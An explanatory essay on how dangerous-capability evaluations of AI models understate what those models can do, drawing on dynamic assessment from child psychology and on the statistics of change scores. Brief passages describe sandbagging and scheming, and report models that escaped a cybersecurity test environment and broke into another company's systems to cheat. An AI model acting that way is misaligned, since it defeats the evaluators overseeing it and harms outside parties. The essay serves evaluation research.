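# Measuring what an AI model can do with help and what it does unaided

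## Why an unaided test score can understate what a model can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through making a pathogen. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the harmful one, let the model attempt them, and score the attempts. Companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

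When a developer decides whether to release a model, a high score on a test for a dangerous capability is a reason to add safeguards or wait, while a low score usually becomes a premise in an argument that the model is safe to release. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, with its supporting evidence, a safety case. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies a premise shared by many AI safety cases, that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not show in testing. Google DeepMind, for instance, has based a safety case on its models' inability to scheme, meaning to work covertly against the people who run them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), external reviewers objected that the tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks, whereas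 the safety case depended on the models lacking the ability altogether.

### A failed test and its possible causes

That objection applies well beyond scheming. A model that fails to exploit a software flaw scores zero whatever the reason. It may lack the skill, but the prompt may also have been badly worded, or the model may have had no way to run code or used up its allowance of computing time halfway through. Or it may have had the skill and held back, either because its developer trained it to refuse such requests or because it recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time, the user's expertise and the scaffold, which is the software that prompts a model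 repeatedly and lets it use tools.

Barnett and Thiergart give an old but still strong example. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory). A project called Naptime then put a new scaffold around the same model without retraining it, and the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

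A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because it measures performance only under the test's standard conditions. A safety case needs an upper bound on the best score anyone could get from the model after release, under any conditions they could arrange. That best score is at least as high as the test score, but the test doesn't show how much higher it could be. Barnett and Thiergart write that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability, while a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is missing.

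Both halves of that are a little too strong. A success can be spurious, because the model met the answers in its training data or because it cheated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and, as CSIS recounts, broken into another company's systems for information that helped them cheat. (They had certainly established a capability, though not by solving the set tasks.)

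A failure can be good evidence of inability if the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the ability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that evaluators give a 30% chance before the test that a model has some ability, and know that a model without it would always fail. If the test misses the ability 60% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the 30% only to about 20%. If the test misses it 5% of the time, a failure lowers the 30% to about 2%. But nobody knows the miss rate. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited a model's best performance. This seems to be the main problem with interpreting a failure, more than any logical asymmetry between success and failure.

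How much an understated score matters depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers could, even if they fall short of its true maximum. That may be feasible against amateurs, but it is much harder against a state, or against anyone once the model's weights have leaked. If the worry is that a model will act on its own against its developers' wishes, outdoing human attackers does not help, because the model might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

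### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance after training, using prompts, tools, computing time, hints or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples or rewards). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that good elicitation keeps evaluators from underestimating what models can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sorts the common methods into two groups. Evaluators either prompt and scaffold a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has not trained to refuse, or fine-tune a model on the specific dangerous task.

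The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what better elicitation would have shown. In the notation above, it is the maximum of S(k) minus S(k₀). For GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, the gap was 95 percentage points, if repeated attempts count as elicitation. The whole gap could be measured in that case because the score reached 100%. Evaluators can usually measure only the part of the gap they have already closed, because better elicitation might raise the score further.

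Distinguishing between having an ability and showing it raises the question of what it means for a model to have an ability it has never shown. The simplest answer is that a capability is success under specified conditions. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities this way, as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". If a short-sighted man can read a road sign only with his glasses, "he can read the sign" is incomplete until someone mentions the glasses. Similarly, "the model cannot exploit this flaw" is incomplete without the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the other conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly recommends that evaluators document the version of the system, the environment, the elicitation procedure and the success criteria, along with the assumptions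 that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.

### What a score measures

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, their paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference, even when evaluators present it as a measurement. Most evaluators simply average the model's results over the questions. That amounts to adopting classical test theory, the oldest model in psychometrics, in which

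φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε an error that averages zero and does not depend on ability. For people this is tolerable, since a tired candidate slips more or less at random. Jo and Wilson think it fails for AI models, whose errors shift systematically with the wording of the question, the settings and the context. They propose something closer to

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

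for each question i. Here s is the shift due to its phrasing xᵢ, r the shift due to settings h (how much randomness the evaluator allows in the output, for example), and g the shift due to context c, such as the standing instructions the model receives.

Because of the extra terms, running the test again may not resolve a doubtful failure. Repetition averages out ε but doesn't change s, r or g if the evaluator keeps the wording, settings and context fixed. A thousand runs with the same poor prompt therefore give a precise average that still understates what the model can do.

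In their worked example, Jo and Wilson assume that the shifts due to phrasing average to zero over all the natural ways of putting a question, which makes capability a kind of average. That seems the wrong measure for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker keeps whichever phrasing works. The best performance within a stated range of conditions is a better measure. Jo and Wilson leave room for this choice, since they hold that no theory of capability is strictly better than the others and offer an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record and justify the theory they used.

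They also survey cognitive diagnostic models, which treat ability as a list of separate skills. In one version, a person can solve a problem only if they have every skill it requires, barring lucky guesses. If a long cyberattack works roughly this way, a model with four of the five necessary skills scores zero, just like a model with none. Supplying the missing skill to both would distinguish them, because only the first could then complete the attack. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a partially competent model might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

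### How often authors leave the conditions out

The omission is routine in the academic literature. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They began with 112,303 database records dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574. Many of the papers concern reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning can often be turned on or off, but researchers disclosed whether it was on in only 21.2% of the full texts on such models. In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, researchers drew conclusions about "AI" as a class rather than about the model they had tested. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration.

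The audit also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best public model of the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median lag was 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. The lag is the audit's least reliable number because most authors do not say when they ran their tests, so the dates had to be estimated. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median lag falls to 3.52 points. The estimated dates may run late, or authors careful enough to give a date may also test newer models. Under either explanation there is still a lag, but its size is uncertain.

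Gringras and Salahshoor use "publication elicitation gap" to mean the difference between the systems a paper tests and the systems a reasonable reader takes it to be about. This is a looser notion than the elicitation gap of a single model, since it includes the effects of both poor elicitation and the model's age. Small losses can compound in both cases. If each of nine testing conditions preserves 90% of a model's performance, and the losses multiply, 39% of that performance remains. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that real conditions interact and can make up for one another. They also reran none of the evaluations, so they cannot say how many of the published failures a better test would have reversed.

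### The model alone, the model with help, and a person with the model

Three quantities have similar names and are easy to confuse. Unaided performance is what the model achieves on a task under the standard conditions, with no help from the tester. Assisted performance is what the same model achieves with a stated kind and amount of help. Human uplift is what a person gains from having access to the model.

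To measure uplift towards harmful ends, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for trials with at least three groups: people with a search engine and other ordinary tools but no model, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio, U = HAI/H, is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If people without the model score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made possible something its users could not do at all. Results can differ sharply between stages of the same route to harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory that found no significant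 effect of AI on completing the multistage work.

Dynamic assessment compares a model's performance with and without help. It doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model helps a person. A model might go from 5% to 70% on a task when an expert gives it the right hint, but still be useless to a novice who doesn't know the hint. Another model might gain nothing from hints because it already solves every task alone, and help that same novice a great deal.

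### Psychology's answer, and how far anyone has carried it over

Psychologists met this problem when testing children. Standard intelligence tests are static, meaning that the examiner gives set instructions and no feedback or help. A child with little schooling may do badly on such a test and yet learn fast, and her score does not distinguish her from one who learns slowly. In dynamic assessment, the tester gives graded help and records how performance responds. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter saw early that this was relevant to machines. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) observes that dynamic tests had not caught on for people, partly because they require so much interaction, which makes them costly and lets in the tester's bias. It suggests automating the tester for machines.

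As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a protocol that applies the full method to dangerous capabilities. It would need a fixed series of steps from slight to heavy help, a rule for moving from one step to the next, a score for the response to help that is separate from starting ability, and some evidence that this score predicts anything. Parts of such a protocol exist for harmless tasks. In *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, Cui and Sachan (2025) look for questions that a model gets right only after seeing worked examples. The "zone of proximal development" is the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

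In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues have one model interview another on programming tasks, offer hints where it fails, and compare the scores before and after. The tested models recovered from many of their failures, and the paper concludes that single-turn tests "severely underestimate" what models can do. However, the interviewer sees the reference solution, and one example hint names the exact function and dataset to use, so part of the improvement may come from the interviewer's help rather than the tested model's own ability.

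Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing graded help in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They show models a growing share of a worked solution on mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, and find that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount shown, even for models that score near zero without hints. They did not try this on safety evaluations, but call that a particularly worthwhile direction for future work. Any claim about what graded hints would reveal of a model's skill at cyberattacks, for example, is therefore still an extrapolation from research on schoolchildren and mathematics problems.

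## How dynamic assessment is carried out with people

Psychologists developed dynamic assessment for children whose low test scores might have some cause other than low ability. Some had received little or poor schooling, and conventional tests draw heavily on past learning, as Vogelaar and colleagues point out. Others took the test in a language they did not speak at home, or did not understand what the examiner wanted. In *Children with Reading Disabilities* (2005), Swanson and Howard review the argument that a wrong answer may only mean that the child misread the instructions.

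The examiner's manner can also lower a score. Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist who worked with deprived adolescents, thought that neutral examiners discouraged the children who most needed encouragement. *The Learning Potential Assessment Device* (Feuerstein, Falik and Feuerstein, 2023) describes how a child who has failed many tests may decide that the examiner does not care about the task and stop caring herself, or may decide that the examiner expects her to fail. It also gives the hypothetical case of a psychologist who calls a child with an IQ of 55 incapable of abstract thought. The child can read, write and do basic arithmetic, but the psychologist attributes this to strong motivation and keeps the label.

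### Two children with the same score

The idea behind the method comes from Vygotsky. In *The interaction between learning and development*, a chapter published in English in 1978, he imagines two ten-year-olds who can both solve problems on their own up to the level of an average eight-year-old. An ordinary test would give both a mental age of eight. Vygotsky's experimenter then helps them, perhaps by demonstrating a solution, starting one and letting the child finish it, or asking leading questions. With help, one child can solve problems at the twelve-year-old level and the other only at the nine-year-old level.

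Vygotsky calls the distance between the unaided and the assisted level the zone of proximal development. This zone is four years for one child and one year for the other, so he expects them to learn differently at school. On his account, unaided performance reflects mental functions that have already matured, while assisted performance also reflects those still maturing.

The two children are a thought experiment, and Vygotsky does not specify the help precisely. If one experimenter demonstrates a whole solution while another asks a single question, the gains of four years and one year may reflect the experimenters as much as the children. The Russian title has a similar ambiguity, because *obuchenie* covers both teaching and learning. The 1978 translation uses "learning", while Stanley Mitchell's 2017 translation, *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, uses "teaching".

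Vygotsky argues that even copying a demonstration reveals something about a child's development, because people can copy only what is already within their developmental reach. A child who is stuck on an arithmetic problem may grasp it at once when the teacher solves it on the board, but no number of demonstrations would get her through a problem in higher mathematics. This argument is plausible when the child has to reconstruct a long solution, but less so when the answer is one word or picture that she can repeat without understanding.

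Vygotsky also claims that what a child can do with help today she will do alone tomorrow. He cites the American researcher Dorothea McCarthy, who found that children did independently at five to seven what they could do only under guidance at three to five. This supports a general order of development. A tester would want to know whether, of two four-year-olds with the same unaided score, the one who responds better to help will later do better, and McCarthy's finding doesn't establish that.

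### Test, teach, retest

The most direct way to turn Vygotsky's idea into a procedure is to test a child without help, teach her, and then test her again on equivalent problems. Milton Budoff used this approach in Massachusetts in the 1970s with pupils whom schools classed as "educable mentally retarded", the official term at the time. He considered the score after teaching the better guide to ability because by then every child had received at least some relevant instruction.

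Feuerstein's Learning Potential Assessment Device, the best-known assessment derived from this design, is a battery of about a dozen tests from which an examiner picks several to suit the person. In one test, the child sees a sequence of numbers and has to give the next two. After a first attempt without teaching, she tries to state the rule, and the examiner teaches any relationships she has missed. She then takes a second test, and the examiner can use a parallel version to check whether the learning lasted. In another test, she copies a complicated geometric figure and draws it again from memory a few minutes later. The examiner goes over her mistakes with her, and she does both drawings again.

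The examiner gives the help without a script. She asks questions, explains, warns of difficulties and has the child sum up their own work. Feuerstein and his colleagues call this mediation, and they intend it to help with more than the current problem. If a child describes a pattern as "green and black lines", the examiner introduces the concepts of colour and shape, because later problems will require them.

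At the end the examiner writes what Feuerstein and colleagues call a profile of modifiability. It records which skills changed and how much teaching, of what kind, the change required. It also records how robust the change was: whether it lasted, whether it held up in a different situation, and whether the child could adapt it to new tasks. The examiner may note scores before and after teaching, but does not rank the child against other children. The profile is meant to show how readily this child changes and how someone should teach her. (The inventors later renamed the device, replacing "potential" with "propensity", because "potential" suggested a fixed quantity.)

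They are wary even of the first, unaided test. In their experience, a child who gives a wrong answer tends to repeat it after the examiner corrects her, as if the error had become familiar. They therefore prefer to infer her starting level from other information or from watching her work during the session. This protects the child from an early failure, but without an unaided score it is hard to tell how much the help improved her performance.

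Vygotsky thought that help brings out functions that are already developing, whereas Feuerstein and colleagues think that mediation can produce ways of thinking that would never have emerged without it. If they are right, the second test partly measures an ability that the examiner has just created, so the result doesn't show that the child had it all along.

### Graduated prompts

In the approach Joseph Campione and Ann Brown presented in *Dynamic assessment* (1985), the tester uses a preset list of hints that runs from very general to nearly complete. She gives a hint only after a wrong answer and stops as soon as the child succeeds. The score is the number of hints the child needed, so a lower score is better. The child then tries transfer items, which require the same rules in a changed form, first without help.

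Wilma Resing's group at Leiden University has since put such hints on a computer. In *Progression and individual differences in children's series completion after dynamic testing* (2019), Touw, Vogelaar and colleagues gave 164 Dutch schoolchildren, mostly seven or eight years old, rows of geometric figures to complete on a tablet. The example below uses their series of hints, but the item and the two children are imaginary.

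The row has six filled boxes and an empty seventh. In order, the filled boxes hold a large orange circle, a large blue triangle, a small orange square, a small blue circle, a large orange triangle and a large blue square. The shape repeats every three boxes, the colour every two, and the size every four (large, large, small, small). The missing figure is therefore a small orange circle. It appears nowhere else in the row, so a child cannot get the answer by copying another box.

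| Help | Mia's answer | Tom's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Large orange circle | Large blue circle |
| 1. Look at the row again and think about what you have to do | Large orange circle | Large blue circle |
| 2. Look at what changes and what stays the same: shape, colour, size, number, position | Small orange circle (correct) | Large orange circle |
| 3. The tablet points out that shape, colour and size change | | Large orange circle |
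| 4. The tablet points out that the size in the answer is wrong | | Small orange circle (correct) |
| 5. The tablet shows the answer | | |

On a static test, both children score zero. With graduated prompts, the score is the number of prompts a child needs, so Mia scores two and Tom four. A child who had to be shown the answer would score five if the demonstration counts as a step. Tom's score does not mean that he needed twice as much help as Mia, because telling a child to look again gives away far less than telling him which part of his answer is wrong.

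Tom's success is also weaker evidence than it looks. There are only two sizes, so once he knows that "large" is wrong, he can switch to "small" without having seen the pattern. If he then completes a transfer item with new figures and a similar size pattern alone, he did learn the rule, only later than Mia. If he again needs four hints, the help probably led him to an answer without teaching him much.

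Touw and colleagues used their hints in a test-teach-retest design. The children took an 18-item test without feedback, then had two training sessions with hints, each with six items, and then took an equivalent test without help. A comparison group did mazes and dot-to-dot puzzles instead of the training. The average share of correct answers rose from 43% to 59% among the trained children and from 42% to 44% in the comparison group, so practice at the test accounts for little of the improvement. The children also explained their answers, so the researchers could study how their reasoning changed as well as whether they were right.

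A person can also deliver scripted hints. In *Dynamic testing and cognitive flexibility* (Stad, 2018), trained psychology students gave them to six- and seven-year-olds who were completing rows of cardboard-style puppets. Stad recorded the number of hints and also sorted the children into three groups: those who scored high from the start, those who improved by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and those who did neither. Stad used these groups to avoid simple gain scores, which can mislead because they ignore where a child started.

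Swanson and Howard chose which hint to give first based on the child's error. In their memory task, a child hears rhyming words such as "car, star, bar, far" and has to repeat them in order. The first hint gives the last word, the second gives the first word, the third gives the two middle words, and the fourth gives the whole list. A child who leaves out a middle word starts with the third hint, while a child who remembers only "car" starts with the first.

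They scored each child before the hints, with the hints, and afterwards without them. On average, the 70 children recalled 2.25 sets of words at first, 3.21 with hints, and 2.70 after the hints stopped. A little under half of the improvement remained, so a tester who looked only at the score with hints would have overestimated what the children could now do alone.

### Testing the limits

Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl changed the conditions of the test itself, an approach they called testing the limits. They used Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which a child picks the piece that completes a pattern. Under the standard condition, the examiner gives the usual instructions and no feedback. Under other conditions, the examiner tells the child whether each answer is right, explains why, or has the child talk through their reasoning. The examiner follows a set procedure for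 each condition and records an ordinary test score. The difference in scores between conditions is meant to show how much the standard format lowers children's performance.

In *Improving Validity By Testing for Competence*, Dillon (1979) applied the method to 120 hearing-impaired children aged six to eleven. Each child took Raven's test and a set of reasoning tasks based on Jean Piaget's work under one of six conditions. Two conditions were plain (the standard test and simple feedback), and the other four required more interaction. Because each child worked under only one condition, the design can compare groups but cannot show how an individual child responds to help.

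The most useful results of this approach show who benefits. Carlson and Wiedl found in 1976 that impulsiveness lowered children's scores less under some of the altered conditions than under the standard one. If having an impulsive child talk through a problem removes much of her disadvantage, part of her low score came from haste. Talking also gives her no information about the solution, so her higher score is easier to interpret than one obtained with hints. An examiner who explains each error, however, is already teaching. Feedback has raised scores on ability tests in some studies and left them unchanged or lowered them in others.

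### Scripted and tailored help

Researchers call scripted help "interventionist" and tailored help "interactionist". According to *Fine-Grained Assessment of Children's Text Comprehension Skills*, the two have different aims. An examiner giving tailored help tries to bring each child to her maximum, while one giving scripted help measures how much instruction a child needs to reach a preset level. A computer can give a scripted test to many children at once, and the results are easier to compare because every child goes through the same procedure. Tailored testing is finer-grained but takes more time and labour, as *The Influence of Computerized Dynamic Assessment on the Learning Potential* also notes.

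Suppose Tom had noticed the size pattern but believed that the row had to end as it began, with a large figure. The fourth hint corrects his answer without revealing that misunderstanding. An attentive examiner might discover it with one question and learn that Tom had seen the pattern, but under the script he scores a four. This is roughly why Feuerstein and colleagues reject scripts, which they think miss small changes and restrict what the child can show. But another examiner might not think of the question, or might talk Tom through the whole problem and credit him with the result. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that individual assessments vary between examiners, and even between sessions, which makes them hard to compare.

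They offer a more standardised group version for research and screening. An adequate result counts in the child's favour, because she managed with limited help. After a poor result, they insist on an individual assessment before anyone draws conclusions about her capacity to change, because the group version may not have included the teaching she needed.

Help can follow a script and still differ from child to child. Swanson and Howard match the first hint to the child's error, and the Leiden tablet points out the wrong part of an answer. With such a script, two testers should help the same child in the same way. But the method only works for errors that the designers foresaw, and it would not have caught Tom's misunderstanding unless they had thought of it.

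The kind of help a tester prefers often depends on their job. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment: a case of unfulfilled potential?*, distinguish dynamic testing, which mostly interests researchers who want to measure reasoning, from dynamic assessment, which mostly interests practitioners who want to help a child. Elliott once asked a leading researcher how his tests could support work with children. The professor replied that this was not his concern because he was a research psychologist.

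### The dispute over Feuerstein's device

The description of Feuerstein's device raises two objections. First, the examiner decides how much help to give and then interprets the outcome, and she wants the child to succeed partly because success reflects well on her. This may make her a better teacher, but it is a poor way to measure. Second, Feuerstein and colleagues hold that what a child achieves in a session is never the limit of what she could achieve. The device can therefore provide evidence that a child can change, but it cannot show that a child is unable to, because a different examiner or a better intervention might have succeeded.

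Elliott and colleagues admire Feuerstein's influence but say that his device was never widely used in schools. They report complaints that teachers find its language inaccessible and that its concepts are unclear, and add that the theory has not been updated to reflect three decades of psychology. They also doubt its central claim that an examiner can identify a child's faulty thinking processes and have them corrected, and that this will improve the child's schoolwork. Training can improve such processes in the laboratory, but the gains tend not to carry over to the classroom. Elliott and colleagues cite Kearns and Fuchs's review of 50 studies, in which few of the programmes that trained thinking skills helped struggling pupils, and even fewer did so without academic teaching.

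Defenders of dynamic assessment mainly reply that critics apply the wrong standard. In *The dynamic assessment approach*, Tzuriel (1992) answered an attack by Frisby and Braden that year, saying they imposed a foreign theoretical framework on Feuerstein's work and ignored recent research that supported its reliability and validity. Feuerstein and colleagues likewise argue that measurement suits stable things, whereas intelligence is a changing state, and that the approach was never meant to compare people.

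This is a reasonable defence of the device as a teaching aid. If an examiner finds a way to get a child past an obstacle, the finding is useful to her teacher even if another examiner would have found a different one. The defence is weaker when someone uses the profile to predict how the child will respond to further teaching or to decide where to place her, and Feuerstein and colleagues recommend the device for both. For those uses, it matters whether two examiners would reach similar conclusions and whether a change in the session lasts outside it. Feuerstein and colleagues say they are still studying how far such changes predict later performance in school and in life.

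## Measuring response to help separately from starting ability

The simplest way to score response to help is to subtract the score without help from the score with it. This works well for a group, such as the trained children in Touw and colleagues' study. *How We Should Measure "Change"* (Cronbach and Furby, 1970) confirms that the difference between two averages is the best available estimate of the average gain. The subtraction is a problem when a tester uses it to compare one child with another, which is mostly how dynamic assessment needs to use it.

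### Why differences between good tests can be poor measures

Every test score contains some luck. Psychometricians describe how much through the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested. If the scores with and without help vary equally widely, then

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability of the two tests − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

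Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.9 are good by most standards. If they correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the difference between their scores is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

To see why gains are less reliable than the scores themselves, suppose that scores on each test have a variance of 100, of which 90 is real and 10 is luck, and that the two scores have a covariance of 80. The variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40, because subtraction removes most of what the two scores have in common. But luck on one test is independent of luck on the other, so the luck variances add up to 20, which is half the variance in gains. If a child gains 6 points more than average, the best guess is that she really gained about 3 points more.

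The reliability of a difference score falls to zero as the correlation between the two tests approaches the tests' own reliability. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, points out that careful researchers create these conditions by giving stable tests of the same ability close together in time. A dynamic test does this within a single session. Mohiyeddini adds that most published evaluations that rely on difference scores report neither the reliabilities nor the correlation, so readers cannot work out how unreliable the scores are.

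Some psychometricians think the textbooks exaggerate how unreliable difference scores are. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, show that difference scores look least reliable when both tests are assumed to have equal spread. Effective teaching often changes the spread, because some people benefit more than others. If scores with help vary twice as widely as scores without it, the difference between the two tests above has a reliability of 0.72 instead of 0.5. Williams and Zimmerman also argue that luck can carry over between tests taken close together (a child who is tired for one is probably tired for the other), so the usual formula then underestimates the reliability of the difference.

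A good measurement can also produce a low figure. If help raises everyone's score by the same amount, there are no real differences in response for a test to detect, and *Beyond classical metrics* notes that even a perfect measure would then have a difference reliability near zero. The coefficient describes how well a test ranks people by their gains, so it gives little information about whether the gains are real.

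### Bereiter's paradoxes and the advice to avoid change scores

In 1963 the psychologist Carl Bereiter described three paradoxes of change scores, which Embretson (1992) summarises in *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability*.

Under the formula above, change scores are most reliable when the two tests correlate weakly. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9, lowering their correlation from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.5 to 0.86. But two tests that correlate at only 0.3 may well measure different things, and then it is unclear what the change score measures.

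The same change can also mean different things at different starting levels. A child who goes from 45% to 50% and one who goes from 94% to 99% have both gained five points, but the second has eliminated most of her errors.

Chance variation in test scores makes gains correlate negatively with starting scores, even when true gains are unrelated to starting ability. Imagine two children who would both average 50 points on the first test. One has a bad day and scores 46, while the other has a good day and scores 54. After the same teaching, both score 60. Their gains are 14 and 6, so the unlucky child looks like a much better learner. This is a serious problem for dynamic assessment, which aims to find people with low scores and large gains, because luck alone will produce some people who fit that description.

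Cronbach and Furby concluded that researchers who ask about gains "would ordinarily be better advised to frame their questions in other ways". To compare two teaching methods, for example, a researcher can assign children at random and compare their final scores, using the first test only to adjust for where they started. To find unusually fast learners, she can predict each child's final score from the first test and whatever else she knows about the child, then look for children who beat the prediction. Cronbach and Furby warn that even then, it is hard to rule out that these children were just lucky.

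They also doubted that a gain measures learning ability. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the first a weight of exactly minus one, and nothing in psychology requires that weight. They preferred to keep the two scores separate and estimate from the data how each relates to later learning. That is good advice for prediction, but it doesn't give a tester a number for the child's response to help.

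### Embretson's model

The psychologist Susan Embretson proposed a way to get such a number in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change* (1991), which extends the Rasch model, a standard tool for estimating ability from right and wrong answers. The Rasch model uses the natural logarithm of the odds of success, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of success, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

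In the ordinary Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal the person's ability minus the difficulty of the item. Embretson added a term for the response to help:

without help: ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

after help: ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + δ − b

Here P is the chance of success, θ the person's starting ability, b the item's difficulty, and δ the person's response to help, which Embretson calls modifiability. If the tester gives a second round of help, the model has another term for the person's response to it.

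The table applies the model to four imaginary people attempting an item of difficulty 0. All four have the same response to help, 1.5.

| Starting ability | Success without help | Success after help | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 8% | 6 |
| −2 | 12% | 38% | 26 |
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 2 | 88% | 97% | 9 |

Help multiplies everyone's odds by about 4.5, but a tester who compared percentage-point gains would conclude that the person starting at 0 had responded five times as well as the person starting at −4. Equal percentage-point gains can also mislead. Going from 2% to 22% takes a response of about 2.6 on this scale, while going from 50% to 70% takes only 0.8.

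The model deals with two of Bereiter's paradoxes and part of the third. A weak correlation between the tests no longer suggests a problem, because the second test should also reflect response to help. The model also predicts different raw gains for people with the same response. The false link between low starting scores and large gains shrinks, because the percentage scale caused some of it, but someone who was unlucky on the first test can still appear to respond well to help.

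The responses in the table are equal only if we accept log-odds as the right scale. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) reports that psychometricians disagree about whether a one-unit difference on such scales means the same amount of ability at every point. Another tester might reasonably measure help by the share of failures it eliminates, which was 6% for the person starting at −4 and 64% for the person starting at 0. Testers may still choose log-odds for its practical advantages, including that it has no ceiling or floor.

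For many tests the choice makes little difference. Embretson reports that estimates of modifiability correlate at 0.95 with raw gains on a fixed test, and she did not expect them to predict much better than raw gains do. The correlation is probably so high because most people in such studies start near the middle of the scale, where a given response produces similar gains in percentage points. The model matters most when people start far apart or close to 0% or 100%. Later versions also account for different kinds of item. The models of Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013), for example, can handle several skills at once and compare how groups of people change.

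### The Air Force study

In a 1992 study, Embretson tested whether response to help, measured this way, predicts anything that starting ability does not. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to predict school grades or teachers' ratings, which partly reflect what a pupil already knew. Embretson wanted an outcome that would reflect new learning, so she chose a subject her participants knew little about.

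The participants were 582 Air Force recruits, about three weeks into basic training. Each took three versions of a computerised test of spatial ability in a session of about an hour. In each item, the recruit saw a flat, unfolded pattern with markings on its sides and chose which of several folded shapes it would make. The versions had different items of matching design, and Embretson randomly assigned recruits to take them in different orders, to separate the effect of help from the difficulty of a particular version.

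The recruits took the first test with ordinary instructions. They then spent about ten minutes on 15 practice items, with hinged wooden models that showed how the patterns folded. After the second test, they had a short lesson in solving the items by mentally lining up the markings on two sides and then folding the third. Then they took the third test.

Average scores rose from 99.7 to 106.5 after the wooden models and to 110.5 after the strategy lesson, a total gain of 0.83 standard deviations. The standard deviation also grew, from 14.5 points on the first test to 18.2 on the second, as Williams and Zimmerman would expect. This would have done little to make a simple difference score reliable. If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, the extra spread would raise the reliability of the gain only from 0.57 to 0.60.

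The outcome was how well recruits learned from a computer tutor that taught them to trace electrical signals through diagrams of logic gates. A simple task, with 298 recruits, covered the conditions under which current flows, and a complex task, with 162, added negation. The table gives the weight of each measure in predicting how well they learned, where 0 means the measure added nothing. Weights for response time are negative because better learners took less time.

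| Outcome | Starting ability | Response to wooden models | Response to strategy lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task, accuracy | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Simple task, response time | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Complex task, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Complex task, response time | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.06 |

Response to the wooden models improved the prediction in every row, and for response time on the complex task it had a larger weight than starting ability. Psychometricians call this kind of improvement incremental validity. Response to the strategy lesson did not significantly improve any of the predictions. The improvement from the wooden models was modest. All three measures together explained about 12% of the variation in accuracy on the simple task and 18% on the complex one. Since response to the wooden models was almost uncorrelated with starting ability, its own share was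 roughly 4 or 5 percentage points.

We can't tell from this study whether cues reveal more about a learner than instruction does, because every recruit had the wooden models before the strategy lesson. Embretson suggests that the recruits may have already made most of the improvement they could by the time the lesson began. A lucky score on the second test would also make the response to the models look larger and the response to the lesson look smaller, which may be why the two responses correlated at −0.25. Embretson could have separated the effect of the kind of help from the effect of its order by giving half the recruits the lesson first.

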